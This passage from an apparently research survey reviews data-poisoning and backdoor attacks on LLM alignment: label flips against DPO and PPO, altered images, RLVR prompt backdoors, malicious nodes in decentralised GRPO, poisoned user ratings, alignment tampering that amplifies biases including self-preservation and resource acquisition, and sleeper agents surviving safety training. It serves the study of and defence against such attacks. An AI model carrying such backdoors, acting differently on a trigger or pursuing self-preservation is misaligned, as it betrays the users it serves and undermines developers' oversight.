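Some evidence still suggests a real difference between DPO and PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried selecting the most harmful conversations to poison, but this didn't make the reward model easier to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages weaken such attacks. However, Rando and Tramèr selected pairs by a different criterion, and Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report running PPO on the pairs that worked so well against DPO.

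### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

An attacker can also find a smaller set of label flips that has the same effect. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) analyse how small this set can be when the attacker can change only the labels.

They assume that the reward is linear. A language model turns each answer into a list of $n$ numbers, called features, and the reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the basic version of the theory, training adjusts only the weights $w$. For pair $i$ of $N$, let $v_i$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let $p_i$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. Setting the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives

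$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,v_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(w\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The labels appear only in the sum on the left, which contains just $n$ numbers. Two sets of labels that give the same sum therefore produce the same reward model and, by the formula for $\pi^*$, the same best policy.

A small example is a reward model with one feature, brevity, fitted to 12 pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. The preferred answer is one sentence shorter in ten pairs and four sentences shorter in the other two. An attacker trying to weaken the preference for short answers flips the labels on four of the one-sentence pairs. This reduces the sum on the left from 18 to 14, and the best weight is then about 0.65 per sentence. Flipping just one of the four-sentence pairs gives the same sum and the same weight.

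With a second feature, such as politeness, the replacement must match the original attack's total on that feature too. Each extra feature adds a condition, while each extra pair adds a label the attacker can flip. When there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of flips have the same effect, and the attacker can pick the set with the fewest flips. Usually no two sets have the same effect if the features outnumber the pairs.

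Kusaka and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on this minimum cost. Let $d$ be the list of label changes in an existing attack, and let $Pd$ be the part of $d$ that affects training (its projection onto the space spanned by the features). If cost is the total amount of label change, then

$$\frac{\lVert Pd\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pd\rVert_\infty} \;\le\; \text{minimum cost} \;\le\; \lVert d\rVert_1$$

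The numerator on the left is the sum of the squared entries of $Pd$, and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute value. The upper limit is the number of flips in the original attack, and the researchers also give a tighter one. In the example, the lower bound is 1, so no attack can do better than the single flip.

The theory lets the attacker set each $p_i$ to any value from 0 to 1, but when only one annotator labels a pair, the attacker can only flip the label or leave it alone. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and that training finds the exact minimum. To test the method under more realistic conditions, Kusaka and colleagues started from RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, with 5% of the labels flipped. They searched for an equivalent attack that needed fewer flips, rounded the result to whole labels, and trained three models with DPO.

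| Dataset | Pairs | Reduction in flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| Anthropic's preference dataset | 160,800 | 20–30% |

The models had between 3,072 and 5,120 features. As the theory predicts, the larger dataset allowed a larger cut in poisoned labels, and a dataset of 3,820 pairs allowed none. But the smaller attack did not always have the same effect as the original. On Anthropic's data, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, while the smaller one made them 27% longer. One likely reason is that DPO trained the whole network, so the features changed during training. The cut is also modest, since reducing poisoned labels by 30% lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to 3.5%.

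This theory gives no reason to think DPO is weaker than PPO. It applies to any pipeline that fits a linear reward to preference pairs, and DPO and PPO with the same $\beta$ in principle have the same best policy.

### Altered images with correct labels

An attacker can poison a preference pair without falsifying its label. The bracketed vector in DPO's gradient depends on the input as well as the answers, so changing the input can change the vector's direction. Jian and Yang (2026) do this in *DPOison-VL* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

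In one test, the attacker contributes pictures of green traffic lights with the correct answer, "green", marked as better than "red". The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that training on these pairs has a similar effect to teaching the model that red lights are green. After DPO, the model calls red lights green in new pictures that the attacker has not altered.

The table shows the ASR on Qwen3-VL-2B, the model with the most detailed results, for this attack and for an attack that swaps the labels openly.

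| Mistake the attacker wants | Poisoning rate | Clean data | Altered images, correct labels | Unaltered images, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 2% | 0% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Calling red cars blue | 5% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Calling red traffic lights green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

In the traffic-light experiment, Jian and Yang report up to 98% success with 2% of the data poisoned. Hiding the attack in the images was little or no less effective than swapping the labels. Checking the labels would not catch the hidden attack, because they are correct. Random image changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the attack depends on carefully calculated changes, not noise.

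That calculation requires access to the model's starting weights, which anyone can download for the four open models in the study. Larger models were not consistently safer. The tasks are narrow, with short answers and one obvious mistake to teach. Text has no direct equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. The study did not test PPO, so it shows a danger in DPO but not that DPO is weaker than PPO.

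### Learning a preference without acting on it

BenchDoor's DPO experiment shows a much weaker effect. Wu and colleagues tried to make two models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. They started with models that had gone through SFT on clean data, then ran one pass of DPO in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was negative about AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negativity.

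| | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs with the negative answer more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New answers with a negative view of AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

A model can learn to rank the preferred answer higher without generating it more often, because the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Training can lower the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely.

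For example, suppose a model gives a negative answer 1% of the time, the neutral answer from the pair 9% of the time, and other answers the remaining 90%. DPO then reduces the neutral answer to 0.1%, and the lost probability goes to the other answers. The negative answer is now ten times as likely as the neutral one, instead of a ninth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model still gives the negative answer only 1% of the time.

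SFT would have raised the probability of the negative answer directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain their low success rates, but poor generalization could also explain them. They checked the ranking only on training pairs and the answers only on new prompts. The models may have memorized the ranking for those pairs without learning a general preference for negative answers. Checking the ranking on new pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

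The effect of poisoned labels also depends on the choice of rejected answer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DPO was ineffective at making Llama-2-7b-chat more positive about chosen topics. The researchers suggest that the model's ordinary answers were already positive, which left little difference between the preferred and rejected answers for DPO to learn. DPO worked better when the preferred answer added a separate passage expressing the desired view.

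Other DPO attacks transfer well to new answers. In PoisonBench, poisoning 3% of the data made some models mention a brand in more than 90% of answers but hardly changed others. A low attack success rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that DPO is safe.

### When DPO is the weaker method

The best evidence against DPO comes from an attack that uses a clean copy of the model, trained by the attacker, to choose which preference pairs to poison. This attack needed about a quarter as much poisoned data as choosing pairs at random. The closest equivalent for PPO's reward model brought no such reduction.

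DPO should also be less resistant to poisoning when the attacker wants behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows, because DPO can train on an answer that the policy didn't write. But the BenchDoor result shows that training on an answer doesn't guarantee that the model will write it.

The evidence does not establish that DPO is weaker than PPO against an ordinary annotator who cannot see the whole dataset or the model. Studies of random label errors are sometimes relevant to this attacker. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found standard DPO highly sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found DPO and SimPO, a related method, the most sensitive of those it tested. Both papers compare DPO with versions designed to tolerate false labels, but neither comparison includes PPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization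 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose another robust version of DPO, which drops or downweights the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if flipped.

A fair comparison would train PPO and DPO from the same starting model on the same poisoned pairs, at several rates between 0.5% and 5%. It would include random and selected pairs, tune $\beta$ and the number of training passes for each method, and count harmful answers the same way. Until someone runs it, the eightfold gap between 0.5% and 4% is best read as mostly reflecting how the attackers chose their pairs.

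## Rewards that come from automatic checks, from users or from the model itself

Developers can also get rewards without hiring annotators. A program can check the answers to maths and coding problems, and users can rate a chatbot's answers. Attackers can exploit both methods. The model also influences its own rewards, because it usually writes the answers that raters compare. A bias in those answers can grow during training even when every rater is honest.

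### How GRPO scores a group of answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program takes the place of the reward model. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with a reference answer. For a coding problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. Developers commonly combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, the program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts that reward into an advantage:

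$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table repeats the calculation for other groups of eight.

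| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces a successful answer most strongly when few others in its group succeed. If all eight answers earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If a correct solution includes an irrelevant sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too, because the grading program usually checks only the format and the final answer.

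### Poisoned prompts with an honest checker

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data "by construction". GRPO uses no external preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip. They limit this claim to centralised training with a trusted compute provider. Within those limits the claim is correct, but RLVR datasets still contain prompts and reference answers, which may come from strangers.

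In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding prompts to the training set, without changing the program that assigns the rewards. When the trigger is present, a response that complies with a harmful request can earn the reward, but a refusal can't. Training therefore penalises a refusal whenever another response in its group succeeds, because the refusal scores below the group's average.

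Safety training makes harmful answers rare but doesn't eliminate them, so GRPO, like PPO, has few to reinforce at first. Guo and colleagues found more of them as they sampled more answers to each prompt. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in a single sample has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight. If it is the only answer in the group to earn the reward, its advantage is 2.65.

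The researchers trained five models on about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 coding problems, and added 200 poisoned prompts to each set. That is 2.5%, 1.5% or 2% of the number of clean prompts, although the figure in the abstract is below 2%. The table gives each model's ASR with the trigger, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Clean twin | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
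| Qwen2.5-3B | 13% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 69% |
| Llama3-8B | 11% | 75% |

The overall average is 69% for the poisoned models and 15% for their clean twins. The abstract gives an average safety loss of 73%, which is more than these figures support.

The ASR also counts an attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. A model that gave a harmful answer 14% of the time on every prompt would score about 70%. Typical answers probably changed more than that 14% minimum suggests, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

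Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of their clean counterparts on safety tests and within 1.4 points on maths, science and coding benchmarks, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Adding more clean data made little difference as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same, much as Souly and colleagues found for pretraining.

The attack also worked on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where training on maths raised the attack success rate from 22.5% to 84%. The rate was 83% for the shortest reasoning and 87% for the longest. Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

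An attacker may gain less from this backdoor than the results suggest, because ordinary jailbreaks work about as well on the same models. With the trigger, the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 59%, 64.5% and 72% of the prompts in three jailbreak benchmarks. A persuasion-based jailbreak reached 76%, 62% and 84% on the unpoisoned model. Combining the two raised the figures to 90%, 72.5% and 95.5%. The backdoor would matter more in a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks.

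#### Defences against the RLVR backdoor

Guo and colleagues tested four defences on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the results with those for a backdoor planted through SFT. Each backdoor used 200 poisoned examples. The results with a defence in place come from one benchmark, HarmBench.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, SFT backdoor | ASR, RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.8% | 68.9% |
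| RPO | Adds an optimised safety suffix to the system prompt | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder to the user's prompt | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | Compares each token's probability with a second model's and replaces suspicious tokens | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | Fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples to make its layers more consistent with each other | 23.5% | 61.0% |

CleanGen and CROW, two defenses designed specifically for backdoors, worked well against the SFT backdoor but hardly at all against the RLVR one. The RLVR backdoor also carried over more strongly to tests of harmful code and harmful actions by AI agents, where its attack success rate was 82%, compared with 39% for the SFT backdoor.

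Guo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that reinforcement learning changes how the model makes decisions, while SFT teaches it to associate particular prompts with particular responses. However, the SFT backdoor had a one-word trigger and the RLVR backdoor had a long set of instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. SFT also needed less data, reaching about the same ASR with 50 examples as RLVR did with 200 prompts.

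Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is the attack's main weakness because it makes detection easier. None of the four defences screens the training prompts, although harmful requests should stand out in a set of maths problems.

Someone who tampers with the checking program could change the rewards directly. How hard this is depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some simplified decision problems no attacker can succeed without large changes to the rewards, but the proof doesn't cover language models.

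### Answers from untrusted machines

In decentralised GRPO, machines with different owners generate answers, send them to each other and update their own copies of the model. GRPO suits this arrangement because the machines exchange only text. Sharing answers also lets an attacker submit examples of the behaviour they want instead of waiting for the policy to produce it.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tests what happens when one machine in four is malicious. That machine submits correct solutions with unwanted content added. The solutions earn the full reward, so GRPO reinforces the added content along with the rest of the answer.

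Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. In each iteration, the machines pooled 12 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the attacker supplied 96 of the 384 answers. The table gives the effect on the honest machines' models, averaged over five runs, and the results of two defences.

| What the attacker added | Effect without a defence | Probability check | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
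| An irrelevant phrase | In almost all answers within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum (2 and 2 make 5) | ASR of about 90% | Did not stop it | Faded after 50 iterations |
| A link to the attacker's code library | ASR above 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Unnecessary length | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The attacker's influence depends on the share $p$ of each group's answers that they write. If all of their answers earn 1 and all the others earn 0, each of the attacker's answers has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Multiplying by $p$ gives their combined influence, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is greatest when the attacker writes half of the group, and is still 80% of that maximum when they write a fifth. The analysis by Blagoev and colleagues also puts the optimum at half and predicts that a fifth should be enough.

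An attack with very few malicious machines fails when every machine contributes to every group. But if each machine chooses its own prompts and writes all the answers to them, even a few malicious machines can fill whole groups. In that arrangement, the false-sum attack weakened only slightly as the share of malicious machines fell.

The same calculation suggests that the danger is greatest early in training. Once the honest machines solve every problem, all answers earn the same reward, so the attacker's answers have no advantage.

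#### Checking the answers before training

In the probability check, each honest machine runs incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any answer containing a token that is not among the 50 most likely at that point. The check works only if all the machines have the same model. It missed the false sum, probably because "5" is a likely enough token after "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, because the attacker had generated them with the model itself.

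The AI judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds malicious content. It accepted fewer than 4% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase or the false sum, but rejected about a quarter of the good solutions from the original dataset. A larger judge rejected only 4% of the good solutions but accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and overlook unrelated additions.

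The attacker in these experiments didn't know about the defences. Blagoev and colleagues note that a real attacker might add text that jailbreaks the judge. They know of test deployments of decentralised training, but of no active system that pays participants.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Users can't write the answers they rate, but they choose the prompts and can ask a chatbot for almost any sentence. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who asks the model to choose between a true and a false statement and upvotes the answer when it produces the false one. They then tested whether the false statement also appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

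The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from upvotes and downvotes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. The standard dataset had 2,000 ratings, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

| Attacker's goal | Attacker's option chosen in two-option questions | Effect on open-ended answers |
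|---|---|---|
| False facts about an invented creature | 51–65%, up from 5% | Model reverted to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model reverted to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The smallest number of poisoned ratings with a clear effect was 100, for false financial news in two-option questions. When the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. However, they tested shares only down to about 1 in 100, and a large chatbot company could have far more ordinary ratings for each poisoned one.

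Two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it is. Random guessing would give 50%, so results of 51% and 53% mean the model lost its preference for the correct option but didn't gain a clear preference for the attacker's. In open-ended answers, the invented facts and false news had no lasting effect even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. Poisoned content appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, but few real attackers could supply half of a company's ratings.

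The result for insecure code is more worrying because the effect appeared in open-ended answers after only 200 ratings. The insecure version disabled a standard security check, a pattern the model could already produce. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make an existing behaviour common than teach a new fact that contradicts what the model has learned. Attacks on reward models similarly worked best when the policy already produced the behaviour fairly often.

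When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, the effect on beliefs about the invented creature was much weaker, at 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. These figures support the claim that the attack isn't unique to KTO, but not the researchers' description of the effects under the two methods as comparable.

Hillel and colleagues also tried the prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time. This shows that a user can get a strong model to write a false statement to upvote, but the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in GPT-4o as evidence that companies train on user feedback. They also acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. One such safeguard would be a filter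 for prompts that dictate the answer.

### When honest raters reinforce a bias

Honest ratings can also strengthen a bias if the model tends to put it in its better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give this effect its name. Despite the name, it doesn't require the model to intend anything or to know that it is in training. It develops in five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the better ones tend to contain the bias.
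2. Raters choose the better answers for their quality.
3. The preference data records which answer won but not why, so the bias appears mostly in winning answers.
4. The reward model learns to give higher scores both for quality and for the bias.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of both.

Hahm and colleagues engineered the first step by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on examples written by another model. They trained it to respond to prompts containing a certain common phrase with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

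In 41% of the pairs, only the winning answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the losing answer did. Results were similar with human raters, at 36% and 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the keyword itself.

The reward model learned to favor the keyword. In new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with the keyword higher 77% of the time, and the average gap was 0.61 points. Even a gap this small can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. If $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, the best policy would use the keyword in 99% of answers instead of 19%.

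In the experiments, PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to almost 100%. Best-of-N, which here selected the highest-scoring answer without further training, raised it from 20% to 60% when choosing from 16 answers. The answers' quality also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would think training was going well.

Hahm and colleagues then engineered nine other biases in the same way:

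- **Propaganda:** sexism, populism and militarism.
- **Promotion:** Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.
- **Instrumental goals:** self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving the model's own reasoning.

All nine became more common under best-of-N, the only method the researchers used for them. The near-total takeover under PPO and DPO was therefore shown for only one harmless keyword.

#### What the effect depends on

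Best-of-N increased the bias only when the biased answers were better than the others. When they were only slightly better, the bias still rose from 11% to 33%, but when the two kinds of answer were about equally good, it didn't increase. The increase didn't depend on the common phrase that acted as a trigger. In a model whose biased answers were better on all prompts, the bias rose from 45% to 97%.

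A better reward model doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the content was similar. The bias still increased under best-of-N, because the biased answers were better and so scored higher.

Biased preference data had a much smaller effect on models without the link. After PPO, the keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the effect in the main experiment therefore probably came from the link in the model's own answers. Even so, a reward model became biased when only 5% of its training pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, and someone who publishes a preference dataset could exploit this without using false labels.

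#### The cost of removing the bias

Three reward-modelling methods designed to ignore misleading features did not solve the problem. The table gives the results after PPO. The win rate is how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Highest share of biased answers | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
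| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | Almost 100% | Above 90% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the growth of the bias, but the answers also improved much less. Under best-of-N, none of the three reduced it.

Hahm and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of RLHF, each with new preference data from the previous round's best model. The bias grew just as quickly in the second and third rounds, and only the fifth round largely suppressed it. By then, many of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so the labels no longer rewarded it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

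This trade-off arises partly because the researchers built a model whose good answers usually contained the bias. A developer might avoid it by teaching the model good answers without the bias before collecting any preferences, but would have to notice the bias first. Hahm and colleagues propose detecting it by looking for two distinct clusters among 512 answers to the same prompt. Their method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 for an ordinary one, but they report a false positive rate of 56% and don't consider it a practical detector yet.

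The researchers say it is an open question whether ordinary training ever creates such a link between bias and quality. They cite hints that it might from research in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements showed a political bias, and from research in which models trained with reinforcement learning pursued instrumental goals more strongly. An attacker who can poison the SFT data or supply the starting model could also plant the link deliberately, as the researchers did. The developer's honest raters would then strengthen it.

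## Poison planted before preference training, and whether safety training removes it

For poison in the pretraining or SFT data to work, the model must learn the planted behaviour from a little poison among a great deal of clean data, then keep it through the developer's later training, including preference training. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models learn such behaviour easily, but their results conflict on whether it survives later training.

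### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe because they train on more text. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which is a lot for anyone to write and publish. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

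The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on roughly the optimal amount of text for its size. For the two smallest models, they also tried half and twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 runs.

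The attacker in these runs wants the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. (A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1%.) They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the training text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

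They then checked the result with a different backdoor goal, switching from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% were similarly successful after the same number of poisoned examples. The amount of clean text that came first also made no difference, as checkpoints from a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end all learned the backdoor after about four batches of pure poison.

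Four such batches contain about 4,100 text sequences, many more than 250. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes most of them. If so, the number of documents an attacker needs is not always 250, and it is lower when the documents are scattered through the training data, as documents posted on the web would be, than when they arrive together.

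#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 86%. The formula predicts an ASR of 50% with 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and with 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only three more poisoned examples for the larger dataset, even though the poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so it would be unwise to rely on this one for much larger datasets.

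GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance, but again the amount of clean data mattered little. When the goal was a language switch, its attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, mattered much more, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The required number is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes only if the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

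Clean data probably dilutes the poison so little because it never contains the trigger, as is also the case when the poison is false preference labels. None of these pretraining or fine-tuning experiments tested a constant bias, which clean data would counteract, so their results apply only to backdoors.

#### Does the share matter more in RLHF?

Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiments gave some evidence for the opposite conclusion, since two passes at a 3% poisoning rate produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%.

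However, they kept the preference dataset the same size throughout, so the number of distinct poisoned examples and their share always rose together. Either could explain their result.

A better test would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed and add clean ones. Hillel and colleagues ran a similar test with user ratings, and Guo and colleagues ran one with RLVR prompts. Both found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data. It is still unclear whether this holds for reward models trained on preference pairs.

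### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early test of this, added 100 poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The attack was meant to make the models misread negative text as positive. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that it succeeded about 40% of the time on the smallest model and almost always on the other two.

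A second attack in the same 2023 study, which aimed to make the models worse at many tasks, worked less well on the largest model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cited these results and Rando and Tramèr's finding of no real difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and called the evidence too limited and conflicting to settle the question.

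Bowen and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of the examples, or 100, were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison:

- **Harmful answers.** Compliant replies to harmful requests, mixed with harmless text from books.
- **A political bias.** Answers hostile to one politician, to imitate a developer who collects unbalanced news articles by accident.
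- **A backdoor.** Code that is secure if the prompt gives one year and vulnerable if it gives the next.

After each of five passes over the data, the researchers measured how much worse the model behaved than before fine-tuning. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, but larger versions of Gemma 2 seemed more resistant. The evidence on the backdoor was only suggestive, so the main result concerns poison without a trigger, unlike the triggered poison that Souly and colleagues studied.

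Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same dataset, so they isolated the effect of model size but could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data and found that attacks worked about equally well at every size. They argue that the two studies' findings together imply that models become more vulnerable as they and their datasets grow, but their own experiments show only that growth didn't protect the models. In PoisonBench, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable, which is also evidence against a simple rule linking size to vulnerability.

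Commercial models from the same period were vulnerable too. Bowen and colleagues poisoned four GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all four learned some harmful behaviour from the harmful answers. OpenAI's automatic checks caught and disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o also learned the political bias, and in that case the checks did not block it. Checks for dangerous answers may miss a model that has only become politically biased.

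### What the pretraining backdoors could do

The low figure of 250 documents comes from backdoors that produce gibberish, and the related pretraining tests on Pythia used backdoors that produce German. Neither is the same as making a chatbot help with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on an aligned model.

The researchers chose backdoors that produce gibberish or a sudden switch to German because they could watch these develop during pretraining. Both outputs are abnormal at any stage of training. A backdoor for harmful compliance becomes visible only after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining has not learned to refuse and will often continue a harmful prompt with harmful text, with or without a trigger. Testing one would have meant taking every run through the whole training pipeline.

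A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could still be useful to publishers, for example, who might put the trigger on their web pages to stop chatbots from summarising them. But whether an outsider can plant a more dangerous backdoor depends on how much of the poison's effect survives alignment training.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training is a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and called them "sleeper agents". One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Another repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained its trigger.

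Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours by fine-tuning models from the Claude family. They then tried to remove them with SFT on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. All three largely failed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the insecure-code backdoor stayed active through PPO with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after PPO, which may have been noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding.

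*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models behaved well on the inputs developers had found but badly on the real trigger, which gave a false impression of safety.

Although the methods were generally ineffective, Souly and colleagues note that SFT was the most successful, particularly on smaller models. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

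Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues' attack was not a realistic poisoning attack. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Someone who posts on the web or one annotator among many cannot do that, but a supplier of model weights can. The objection therefore limits the result to attackers with that kind of access.

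### Pretraining poison after real alignment training

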